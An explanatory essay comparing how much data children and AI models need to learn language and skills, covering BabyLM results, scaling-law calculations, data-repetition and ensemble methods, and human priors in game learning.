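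A model can also learn something from sound alone. Pplware's *Esta IA aprendeu milhares de palavras apenas a ouvir um bebé* reports that researchers at Princeton University trained models on recordings from children's homes covering roughly their first 1,000 days. The results were modest at first but improved considerably when the researchers replayed short clips to the models, imitating how human memory consolidates. The models eventually recognised thousands of words. Recognising a word's sound falls short of knowing its meaning, though, and replay uses extra computation to learn more from the same data.

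### Broader tests of head-camera learning

Results have been poorer when researchers test models on more than the names of common objects. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) describes an earlier model, trained from scratch on recordings from three children, that fell far short of young children's abilities. *The BabyView dataset* (2024) introduced 868 hours of sharper video from children aged six months to three years. Models trained on it improved with more data in every area, from grammar to judging depth, but did worse than models trained on curated collections.

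*Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. A learner has to work out both when the thing a parent mentions is in view and where it is in a cluttered frame. Parents speak only now and then, often about something the camera isn't showing. A photograph on the web usually comes with a caption that describes it, so a model trained on web data avoids much of this problem. Children solve it themselves, perhaps by following a parent's eyes.

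In May 2026, researchers at Meta and three universities, Frank among them, turned this into a public competition. In *EgoBabyVLM Challenge*, Lin, Rust and colleagues ask entrants to train a model on about 863 hours of BabyView video and nothing else. The language part of the test, described in Meta's *Leaderboard*, has some 3,700 trials on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence. It tests each model only on words from that model's training data. The organisers also train the same kind of model on a curated set of captioned images to show what the method can do with cleaner data.

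*EgoBabyVLM* (2026) states that children learn to connect language to the world from limited input better than the best large models do. According to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, leading models did worse than expected on the paper's untidy footage. Adding images has not easily reduced the number of words models need either, since entrants in BabyLM's image track have struggled to use them to improve their models' language.

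These failures don't prove that children have a better algorithm, because the 863 hours of video are only about a twentieth of a four-year-old's waking life, come from many different homes, and leave out touch and any chance to act. But the data can't be the whole problem. DonanımHaber reports that Frank's team has tried a new type of model on the same recordings and found it better at learning how objects move and what causes what.

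## What models learn from a child's amount of text

Text allows a cleaner comparison than video, because researchers can train a language model on about as many words as a child hears and test what it learns. Entrants to the BabyLM Challenge have done this every year since 2023. The Strict track allows at most 100 million words of training text, and the Strict-Small track allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

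### The text and the tests

The organisers of the first round, Warstadt and colleagues, supplied the text and took 56 per cent of it from speech or scripts, because children mostly hear language before they read it. The largest source was film subtitles, at 31 per cent. Speech addressed to children made up only 5 per cent, since researchers have transcribed less than 10 million words of it. Later versions contain more of this speech, and entrants may now substitute their own text. The corpus resembles a child's experience much more in size than in content. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the organisers had to remove racist and sexualised passages for the 2026 round.

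The main test of grammar is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in "The keys to the shed are lost" and "The keys to the shed is lost". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. A supplement covers questions and dialogue.

GLUE tests understanding with tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same thing. The organisers' small models did no better than chance at first, so entrants train their models further on labelled examples of each task before testing them.

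MSGS measures how a model generalises. Researchers train the model to sort sentences into two groups, using examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule is superficial, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the", and the other is grammatical, such as whether it contains an adjective. They then test the model on sentences for which the rules give different answers. A model that always follows the grammatical rule scores 100, and one that always follows the superficial rule scores −100.

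### A close match in 2023

The table gives the main results from the first round, as percentages except for MSGS.

| Learner | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 89 | 87 | |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 84 | 26 |
| RoBERTa | about 30 billion words | 87 | 79 | 24 |
| ELC-BERT, winner in both tracks | 100 million words | 85 | 78 | 47 |
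| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80 | 74 | 29 |
| Organisers' best starting model | 100 million words | 75 | 70 | 13 |

The human score on BLiMP is for individual adults, and pooling several adults' answers raises it to 96. The human score on GLUE comes from Nangia and Bowman (2019) and covers all of GLUE, while the challenge uses a different selection of tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

ELC-BERT scored 74 overall, compared with 71 for Llama 2, a Meta model trained on about 15,000 times as many words. That lead comes entirely from MSGS, which the organisers gave a fifth of the weight. Without MSGS, Llama 2 is about a point ahead. Llama 2 also had to do the GLUE tasks from instructions and examples in a prompt, whereas the small models had extra training on each task. The BLiMP result is more impressive, because a model trained on 100 million words did about as well as models trained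 on hundreds or thousands of times more.

ELC-BERT is a version of LTG-BERT, a design from the University of Oslo that combines several small improvements to the transformer. For example, LTG-BERT handles a word's identity and position separately when relating words to one another. ELC-BERT also gives each layer a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. Like BERT, these models learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next word from what came before.

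The models also trained on the same text many times. ELC-BERT trained for more than 450 passes through the 100 million words and more than 2,000 passes through the 10 million. The 450 passes come to about 45 billion words. At 11 million words a year, a person would take about 4,000 years to hear that many. Brains do replay some experiences, but nobody thinks a child goes over every sentence hundreds of times.

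The most popular idea, which 13 of 31 teams tried, was curriculum learning, in which a model sees easy material before hard material, as a pupil does. The teams ordered the text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how poorly another model predicted it. Few of these orderings helped, and a team that systematically compared many of them found no consistent benefit. This fits Knoche's doubts about the importance of a curriculum in childhood, though bad measures of difficulty could also explain the failures.

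Warstadt and colleagues expected models to reach human scores on these tests "possibly within the next few years", but models' scores on BLiMP have barely changed since then.

### From 2024 to 2026

The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. A small change to how it fills in hidden words lets one network do both. The model predicts each hidden word at the position just before it, as a next-word predictor would. GPT-BERT scored 81 on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86 after 100 million, about the same as the best models of 2023.

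A third of its training text came from the BabyLM corpus, a third from educational web pages, and a third from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by another language model. Only about a tenth of the text was speech addressed to children. Cosmopedia complicates the comparison with children because the model that wrote it was trained on vastly more than 100 million words, and some of what it learned presumably passed into the text. Parents also draw on a lifetime's knowledge when they simplify something for a child, but they acquired that knowledge from far less language than the model did.

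Models trained with more computation tended to score higher in 2024, so in 2025 the organisers limited how many words a model could process, counting repeats. The limit came to about ten passes through the training data in each track. They chose not to limit computation itself. Choshen and colleagues think entrants are unlikely to use more of it than a child does, and they are almost certainly right. The organisers' own 100-million-word GPT-BERT has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, which took roughly 1.2e18 FLOP. On the central estimate of the brain's speed, a child's brain does that much in twenty minutes. BabyLM therefore matches a child's amount of text but leaves models with a tiny fraction of a child's computation, which may cause some of their failures.

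The 2025 round added tests of whether a model can track objects as they move between boxes, and whether it can infer that what is true of a category also holds for its members. It also scored how closely models resemble people, for example by comparing a model's predictions with how long people take to read each word, or its past tenses for invented verbs with the ones people prefer. These scores are mostly correlations, so even a good model would fall well short of 100. The table shows results from Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. The tests had changed too much to compare these results with those from earlier years.

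| Track | Model | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | GPT-BERT, mixed version (organisers' baseline) | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| Strict | GPT-2 (organisers' baseline) | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| Strict | Simple Diffusion, winner on language tasks | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| Strict | CLASS-IT, winner on human-likeness | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| Strict-Small | GPT-BERT, mixed version (organisers' baseline) | 57.3 | 13.4 |
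| Strict-Small | AMLM-Hard-Decay, winner on language tasks | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| Strict-Small | MoEP, winner on human-likeness | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| Interaction | BLM, winner on both | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| Interaction | SimPO (organisers' baseline) | 54.1 | 20.4 |

No entrant in the Strict track beat the previous year's winner on either measure. In Strict-Small, the gain on language tasks was one point. After the organisers limited repetition, models trained with more computation no longer scored clearly better in these two tracks. Language ability and human-likeness did not always go together. AMLM-Hard-Decay came first on the language tasks but did worse than every baseline on human-likeness.

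The organisers plan to present the 2026 results at a workshop in Budapest in late October. Early scores don't suggest a breakthrough. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the new leaderboard was 80.75 on 6 May. A new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes an entry to it that scored 11 points above its baseline and ranked first when submitted. Part of the gain came from using a large language model to summarise the English text and translate it into the other two languages, so a model trained on more text again helped produce the training data.

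### Grammar that children rarely hear

Linguists have long argued over how children settle on the right grammar when the sentences they hear are consistent with many grammars. Noam Chomsky concluded that children must be born with constraints specific to language. Some researchers say that language models have refuted his argument, which is known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

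The BLiMP scores show that a learner with no built-in grammar can acquire much of English grammar from a child's amount of text. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) points out that BLiMP mostly covers common constructions, while Chomsky's argument is about rare ones. On PoSH-Bench, which tests these rare constructions, a version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent. It did little better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

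Long-distance questions are a good example. In "What did the dog bury in the garden?", the word "what" is the object of "bury", but it comes at the start of the sentence instead of after the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "bury" the gap. A sentence can have more than one gap. "Which cake did Anna bake and Ben eat?" has one after "bake" and another after "eat". English speakers reject "Which cake did Anna bake and Ben eat the bread?", which fills the second gap, even though they have probably never heard anyone discuss such sentences. Lan and colleagues (2024) trained small models on about 10 million words of conversation with children and tested them on sentences like these. Bazin and colleagues report that the models scored barely above chance.

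Yes-or-no questions have given similar results. To turn "The boy who is smiling can sing" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the auxiliary of the main clause, and not "is", the first auxiliary in the sentence. Children seem to learn this rule, which is based on structure. Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained models on speech from children's homes and found that the models failed to follow it.

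These failures show that nobody has yet trained a model that matches a child's grammar on a child's amount of data. According to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite, children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. Frank's figures suggest that some have heard only 6 million. The failures don't show that children inherit a grammar, because the models were small and children might get the right preference from somewhere else, such as understanding what the speaker means.

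BLiMP is also an easier test than it looks, because a model only has to give the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. People can tell that a sentence is wrong without comparing it to another. Models trained to fill in hidden words score best, but they can't produce sentences in the usual way, one word after another, as children learn to do.

Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that models and infants compute differently. That conclusion seems premature, because both kinds of text may contain enough examples of the grammar BLiMP tests. The result is still evidence against the idea that parents' simplified speech is especially good training data, at least for a network that learns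 only from text.

### What a child knows besides grammar

The gap in data between people and models is small for the grammar that BLiMP covers. A model needs perhaps a few times as many words as a child to score within three points of an adult, and Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words, came no closer.

A child who has heard 100 million words can also reason, follow instructions and hold a conversation. On EWoK, the challenge's test of basic world knowledge, models choose which of two statements fits a situation. The 2025 entries all scored below 60 per cent, when guessing would score 50. The test includes physical and social facts that most children learn by living among objects and people, so a lack of sensory experience could explain some of the failure. But models trained on far more text do much better, also without sensory experience.

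Pragmatics concerns what a speaker means, as opposed to what the words mean. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, relevant, clear and informative enough. For example, "On Earth" is a true and grammatical answer to "Where do you live?", but it is not informative enough. Askari and colleagues (2025) tested whether BabyLM models could recognize which answers meet these expectations. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but all did worse than children. They were worst at judging whether an answer gives the right amount of information.

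BabyLM models also lack in-context learning, so entrants need to train them separately for each GLUE task. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that the components a transformer uses for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 19 times the Strict budget. Lee and colleagues produced more of these pattern-matching components by first training models on simulated grids, so a better starting point might make them develop sooner. A child of six can learn a card game from a short explanation and one practice round. This ability matters far more to Patel's side of the argument than choosing between "is" and "are".

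### Whether children choose better data

A BabyLM model learns from the text it is given. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, has long argued that children learn more like scientists, by doing things to find out what will happen. With Yiu and Kosoy (2023), she argued that language models are very good at passing on what people have already discovered, but that children are better at discovering new things for themselves.

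Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) found that young children notice when evidence is ambiguous. They showed preschoolers a box with two levers and two toys that popped up. When someone pressed both levers at once, so the children couldn't tell which lever raised which toy, they tended to keep playing with that box even when offered a new one. When they had seen each lever work separately, they preferred the new box.

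A learner that chooses its own examples can, in principle, need far fewer of them. Suppose a learner must find an unknown cut-off between 0 and 1 to within a distance ε, and each example shows whether a number is above or below the cut-off. With random examples, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε of them before two fall close enough on either side. A learner that chooses each number can repeatedly test the midpoint of the remaining interval, halving it each time, and needs only log₂(1/ε) examples. If ε is 0.001, that is 10 examples instead of about 1,000.

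Savings on this scale depend on the learner knowing which question to ask and getting a reliable answer. They shrink quickly when answers are noisy or when there are many things to learn at once, as in language. Chouinard (2007) found that preschoolers asked more than one question a minute when talking with adults. But babies can't ask questions, and by the time children can, they have already learned a good deal of grammar.

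BabyLM entrants have tried weaker forms of choice. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that letting a model's errors or uncertainty determine what it trains on next works better than having people sort the text from easy to hard. AMLM-Hard-Decay similarly hides the words it predicts poorly more often, which helped it gain its one point. But a team that added active selection to GPT-BERT in the Strict-Small track scored 50.3 on the language tasks, lower than any of the organisers' plain versions. All these models choose from a fixed stock of text and can't create the evidence they are missing, as the children with the box did, so their results don't tell us much about Gopnik's claim.

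Gwern objects that children often choose badly, as when they watch the same video hundreds of times. But when Crawley and colleagues (1999) showed preschoolers the same episode of *Blue's Clues* on five consecutive days, the children understood more of it each time. A child may stop learning from a video long before she stops asking for it, and Gwern is right that nobody has shown that children's choices are close to the best available. Still, the midpoint example suggests that fairly good choices can save a lot of data on some kinds of problems, and learning how a toy works is closer to those than learning English is.

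### Learning from other people

The case for social learning is stronger for infants. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) had Mandarin speakers play with and read to nine-month-old American babies for twelve sessions. The babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds that English doesn't use. Babies who instead watched or listened to recordings of the same speakers showed no measurable learning.

In the 2025 interaction track, entrants tried to give models some of this benefit. A small student model could learn from a larger teacher, usually a version of Meta's Llama, but had no access to the teacher's parameters or word probabilities. In the organisers' system, the student completed a passage, the teacher corrected the completion, and the student trained on the correction. The winner, BLM, wrote story endings, which its teacher graded for readability, coherence and creativity. BLM learned from these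 grades by reinforcement learning.

BLM scored 54.4 on the language tasks, slightly less than plain GPT-2 scored in the Strict track without a teacher. However, its developers found that fewer than a million words of this exchange made its stories more coherent. Padovani and colleagues (2025) trained a model to prefer suitable replies in conversations between children and their carers. It became better at choosing replies, but its grammar and world knowledge stayed the same. The organisers have since closed the interaction track as a separate competition, partly because none of its entrants had outperformed those in the Strict track.

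These results are weak, but they come from ten models in one year. A single grade for a whole story conveys far less information than a parent pointing at a dog and saying "dog". The student and teacher have no shared surroundings to talk about, and the student has no questions of its own. Feedback seems to improve how a model uses language it already has, much as Frank's chatbot example suggested.

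Evidence from other cultures makes conversation a less convincing explanation of how children learn grammar. Cristia and colleagues (2019) found that Tsimane adults in the Bolivian Amazon speak very little directly to young children, yet the children learn to talk. Studies of families in the United States, however, found that speech addressed to a child predicts her vocabulary but overheard speech does not. If that is generally true, children learn little from most of the 100 million words in the usual estimate, so they learn from even less language than the published ratios are based on.

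## How far larger models and more computation can replace data

BabyLM models train on about as much language as a child encounters, but they are far smaller than a child's brain. The organisers' model has about 120 million parameters, while a person has roughly 100 trillion synapses, nearly a million times as many. Larger networks learn more from each example, so Knoche and others think size explains part of the human advantage. If size explains most of it, developers could match human sample efficiency by building bigger models, without a new learning algorithm.

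### What an infinitely large model would save

Patel rejects this explanation in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay because of a calculation that takes only a few lines. It starts from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted in the Chinchilla paper:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is a model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from having too small a model, and the third is the extra error from having too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

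Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets less text. At the best balance, making the model 1 per cent larger and the text 1 per cent smaller leaves the error unchanged. The larger model lowers the second term by α per cent and the smaller text raises the third by β per cent, so

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The second term is therefore β/α times the third, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the third.

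Now suppose that the model grows without limit while its error stays the same. The second term vanishes, so the third can grow until it equals the old total. The amount of text now needed, D′, satisfies

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

and the data needed has fallen by a factor of

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This factor is about 8.5 with Hoffmann's exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found mistakes in the original fit and re-estimated the exponents as about 0.35 and 0.37, which makes the factor about 7. Patel rounds it to 10 and compares it with a gap of thousands to millions. He adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. That is true of any constants close to the measured ones. If α and β were equal, for example, both would have to be about 0.075 for an infinite model to need 10,000 times less text.

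A real model has to be finite, and the last part of the saving in data takes an extremely large amount of computation. The table uses Hoffmann's exponents to show what it takes to reach the same error with less text, starting from a model with the best balance between size and training text.

| Text needed | Parameters | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| half | 2.4 times as many | 1.2 times as much |
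| a quarter | 12 times as many | 3 times as much |
| 1/4.5 | 20 times as many | 4.4 times as much |
| an eighth | 12,000 times as many | 1,500 times as much |

The model in the third row is roughly the size of a brain, if a synapse counts as one parameter and a frontier model has the 5 trillion parameters that Patel guesses. A synapse, or the neuron it belongs to, may be equivalent to many parameters, but this hardly affects the argument, since even an infinite number of parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 8.5.

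### Where the calculation is weakest

Patel's factor of ten applies to a model at the Chinchilla balance, and many models are far from it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the balance at about 20 tokens per parameter and note that developers who want a cheap model to run may use 2,000. Such a model has more text than its size can make good use of, so enlarging it saves more. If a model trains on k times as many tokens as the balance calls for at its size, the formula becomes

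D/D′ = [1 + (β/α)k^β]^(1/β)

For k = 100, this gives a factor of about 140, or 180 with the exponents Besiroglu and colleagues found. If a model trained on 15 trillion tokens was a hundred times past the balance, making it infinitely large could reduce the gap between it and a thirteen-year-old from 110,000-fold to about 800-fold. The remaining gap still supports Patel's argument, but size could matter much more than his factor of ten suggests.

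The first part of this saving would also reduce training costs. By the same formula, a developer could replace the overtrained model with one 4.4 times as large, trained on a sixteenth of the text with about a quarter of the computation. However, the larger model would cost roughly 4.4 times as much to run.

The law is less certain so far outside the range of the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to more than 400 models of one general design, none much larger than 16 billion parameters, trained on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, in effect using each passage once. The formula also assumes that model size and the amount of text contribute separately to the error. It has no term for the possibility that a much larger network might find patterns in a small text that a smaller one would miss however long it trained.

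Another difficulty is that L measures how well a model predicts the next token, which people apparently do worse than GPT-1. Patel's calculation keeps L fixed, but a person doesn't match a frontier model on L. The law shows how much text a transformer needs to predict text well, but working out how much it would need to reason as well as an adult would require a scaling law for reasoning.

Evidence from biology also counts against size as a full explanation of human sample efficiency. Gwern points out that people can lose half of their brain early in childhood with surprisingly little damage to their intelligence, and that ravens and parrots do remarkable things with small brains. The scaling law is consistent with the childhood cases, because a network with far more parameters than its data can use would lose little if half of them disappeared. But in that case, the lost half of the brain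 can't have greatly reduced the amount of data needed.

### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Developers can also use extra computation to go through the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) fitted a formula for the value of doing so. If U is the amount of distinct text and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, the text is worth as much as

U[1 + 15.4(1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

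tokens of fresh text. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the original amount. Forty passes are worth only about 15 times as much, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16.4 times. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey, advises developers who are short of text to put extra passes first.

Kim and colleagues found that ordinary repetition eventually does harm, which Muennighoff's formula can't represent. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. After too many passes, the models began to memorise the text, and their error on new text rose. Larger models had the same problem. One with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, contrary to the Chinchilla law. A large brain would likewise gain little from its size without some protection against memorising.

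The researchers' first remedy was stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising. They used weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep supporting it. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, error fell steadily as the models grew, even at 140 times the size given by the Chinchilla balance for so little text. The part of the error due to limited model size shrank almost in proportion to 1/N, much faster than in Hoffmann's law. But this also means that a model gets most of the benefit of size before it becomes very large.

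Their second remedy was to train several models on the same text and average their predictions. Each model started from different random settings and processed the text in a different order. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower error than a single regularised model was expected to reach at any size. One theory is that when any of several features of the data would be enough for a prediction, a single network learns only one of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones.

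The researchers measured the gain by calculating how much text their baseline would need to reach the same error. The baseline already repeated its training text, using the best number of passes and the best model size. It would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combined method with infinitely many infinitely large models, and 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they actually trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

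They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that error fell at almost the same rate under every method as data increased. The data saving therefore seems to stay at about fivefold as the amount of text grows, although 1.6 billion tokens is nearly 10,000 times less than a current model's training text. A constant saving shifts the scaling curve without making it steeper. Patel thinks that people are on a different curve, and these methods don't move models onto it.

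An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, but a single model can keep most of the gain. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. This method, called distillation, preserved 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement, and the small model took an eighth of the computation to run. Distilling a single model into a new one of the same size and design also helped. The new model did about as well as the best result expected from regularisation alone at any size.

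The paper's largest reduction in data, a factor of 17.5, came from training Meta's existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, compared with 39.2 for a single model trained in the ordinary way on all 73 billion tokens. But part of the gain came from fixing poor settings. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text was enough to raise the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens was not given this change.

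### Writing new text from old

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so a model gets no direct signal that two articles explain the same idea. Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to use that signal with a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They found pairs of similar documents in the training text and trained a model to write the second document in each pair after reading the first, which required it to infer what the two had in common. That model then wrote new documents based on the whole collection, and the researchers added these to the training text. A new document might explain the same idea in a different style or from another angle.

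Unlike the model behind Cosmopedia, Yang's writing model learned only from the text it was meant to supplement, although a separate model trained elsewhere helped to find the similar documents. The researchers tested the method on models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The method worked better than simply repeating the text, and achieved up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much distinct text would have brought. If test scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, that is equivalent to having about six times as much text. This is stronger evidence than a result on 200 million tokens, because the experiment was much closer to commercial scale.

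### Competitions and companies

A public competition, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, now pushes the fixed-data approach further. Entrants train models on 100 million tokens of web text, or about 75 million words, which is fewer than a child is usually estimated to have encountered by age thirteen. They can use as much time and computation as they like, and the model with the lowest error on unseen text wins.

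In March 2026, within weeks of the start, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) claimed a tenfold saving in data, with an ensemble of 18 billion parameters in total matching the performance a standard model would normally need a billion tokens to reach. The saving is twice the limit Kim and colleagues estimated, but the two figures have different baselines. Entrants also spent those weeks choosing changes that reduced error on one set of test passages, which can make a method look better than it would on fresh ones. Still, the result points in the same direction as the earlier work, and progress has been quick on a problem few people had tried to solve.

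Investors are funding companies that seek much larger savings in data. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco start-up founded in late 2025, estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. The Decoder reported that the company was considering new training objectives and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters used to train nearly all neural networks. Core Automation, started by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims to train models on a hundredth of the data.

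*AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October, citing Bloomberg, that the company had raised a further $1 billion at four times its January valuation. The company has no product, but its founders expect demand for AI to outgrow the supply of both data and chips, and they have been rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips. That work could be very profitable even if the company never solves the harder problem of finding a better learning algorithm, so its valuation is weak evidence that investors expect it to find one.

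### Gwern's very large network

The ensemble in the Slowrun competition had 180 parameters for every token of text. A brain with 100 trillion synapses that has taken in 200 million tokens of language has 500,000 synapses per token. Gwern proposes training a network with a ratio much closer to the brain's, and predicts that its behavior would be qualitatively different.

Gwern's explanation is that current models settle too early on solutions that depend on memory. A network trained on a huge amount of text can predict most text by combining facts, shortcuts and rough rules. Learning the underlying rules would help it more on unfamiliar problems, but training does little to move it away from a solution that already works. People remember much less of what they read, and Gwern suspects that this forgetfulness helps them generalise.

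Part of the evidence comes from an effect called grokking. Researchers trained a small network on simple arithmetic until it had memorised the answers to every training problem but still got nearly every new one wrong. When they kept training it, sometimes for a very long time, it began to solve the new problems too. By then it had replaced the memorised answers with a general procedure. Strong regularisation made this change more likely.

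To produce this in a language model, Gwern would start with a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, perhaps more than 100 trillion. It would have many layers and use every parameter for every token. The training text would be about the size of the BabyLM corpus, chosen to be as varied as possible and to contain little worth memorising. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, would repeatedly rise to a very high level, pushing the network out of its current solution, and then fall, letting it settle into a new one. Gwern calls this catapulting and compares it to the stages of childhood, in which children often get worse at something before they get better.

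The proposal is feasible on paper. A pass through 100 million words with 100 trillion parameters would take about 8e22 FLOP, so the computation used for GPT-4 would be enough for 250 passes. But storing the parameters would take more than a thousand of today's data-centre chips, and the method needs many small updates in sequence, which a large cluster can't speed up much. Gwern suggests smaller tests first. One is to train small models on arithmetic and check whether catapulting makes them improve faster with scale on the hardest problems. Another is to train a small image classifier this way and check whether it becomes harder to fool with tiny changes to a picture, a well-known weakness of current classifiers.

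Nobody has tested the full proposal, and the Chinchilla law's forecast is discouraging. It predicts that a network trained on 133 million tokens, however large, would have an error of about 3.9, equivalent to a perplexity of 48. A large model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a perplexity of about 6. Gwern could answer that people are also poor at predicting text, and that the law describes the kind of training he wants to replace. This answer is fair, but it makes the proposal hard to refute. Gwern expects the network to do badly on ordinary tests until late in training, so a failed run could mean that the idea was wrong, that the settings were wrong or that the run was stopped too soon. The arithmetic test is the best place to start because it needs few resources and has a clear measure of success.

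Kim and colleagues' results support part of the idea, since very large networks learned more from a small amount of text when the researchers regularised them heavily. But the improvement was smooth, and weight decay was enough to produce it. They saw no sudden change to a different kind of solution, which Gwern would need to explain a gap of thousands of times. Their networks were also far smaller than the one he has in mind.

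### Whether saving data costs computation

Knoche expects that developers will increasingly have to use extra computation to save data. Most of the savings above required it. Each of Kim's five models made about 16 passes through the text, which took roughly 1.3e20 FLOP in all. Under the Chinchilla balance, a model for the same text would have 10 million parameters, and training it for one pass would take one ten-thousandth of the computation. The smaller run would produce a worse model, but a developer who could collect four times as much text would get the same improvement as the ensemble with far less computation. Yang's method also takes extra computation, to compare documents and write new ones, and so does practising inside a world model.

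Replacing data with computation is becoming more attractive because computation is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining increases fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3 per cent. At those rates, developers would have 64 times as much computation after three years but only about 9 per cent more text.

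Some methods save both data and computation. Training models on cellular automata before text reduced the amount of text they needed by roughly 30 to 40 per cent, and this extra training took little computation. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats it as an alternative to regularisation and ensembles, since all three use computation after real text has run out. Better rules for updating parameters can also save both. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a recent rule called Muon reached the same error as the usual rule with only about half the computation. If that saving is divided evenly between a smaller model and less text, it cuts the text by nearly 30 per cent. Making overtrained models larger would save much more data and computation during training, but the models would need more computation every time someone used them.

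So far, methods that save both data and computation have produced modest gains, apart from undoing a choice that developers made for commercial reasons. Knoche takes this as a sign of what lies ahead. But researchers found the larger gains under conditions they had chosen. Slowrun doesn't penalize heavy use of computation, so entrants have good reason to look for methods that use a lot of it and no reason to economize. The results show that computation can replace some data, but they provide little evidence about whether a method that saves a great deal of both exists.

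Comparisons with the brain offer some support to each side. On the central estimate of its speed, the brain does a few thousand times as much computation for each word a person hears as Kim's ensemble did for each token of text. It therefore seems to use a lot of computation to learn from little data, as Knoche would expect. But a person hears so few words that a lifetime of learning still takes less computation than training GPT-4 did, which is why Byrnes expects a better algorithm to need less data and less computation. No experiment has yet trained a model on as little text as a child hears with as much computation per word as the brain uses.

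## How fast humans and trained models pick up new skills

Comparing a child with a network that starts from random numbers doesn't separate how well each learns from how much each already knew. Hinton's comparison of a student with a large language model partly avoids this problem, because both already have a great deal of background knowledge. Researchers can give both the same unfamiliar task and measure how much practice each needs. Video games are useful for this because researchers can invent new ones and count a player's moves exactly.

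### Games learned from scratch

In most early experiments, only the human player had any background knowledge. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much that knowledge helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), which Knoche cites. They changed how a simple game of platforms and ladders looked without changing its rules. One version replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks. Another covered the background in a texture that hid which surfaces a player could climb. A third made things that worked the same way look different, and a fourth turned the whole screen on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways.

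Individual changes slowed players down substantially, and hiding the main cues about objects all at once slowed them tenfold, the result Knoche cites. Players then moved almost at random, and many resorted to memorising a sequence of moves. A curiosity-driven reinforcement learning program, tested on a smaller game, was barely affected by most of the changes because it had never used those cues.

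Even in the hardest version, players knew that objects persist and that pressing a key moves something on the screen. The tenfold slowdown therefore underestimates how much people's priors help in such a game.

Tsividis and colleagues (2021) did the reverse and gave human-like knowledge to a program. It assumes that a game contains several kinds of objects, some of which pursue goals, and that fixed rules determine what happens when two kinds touch. The program infers the rules that best explain its observations, tries collisions it hasn't yet observed, and plans by simulating the game under its current rules. On 90 new Atari-style games, it learned within minutes of play, about as fast as people did, while standard deep learning programs needed far more play.

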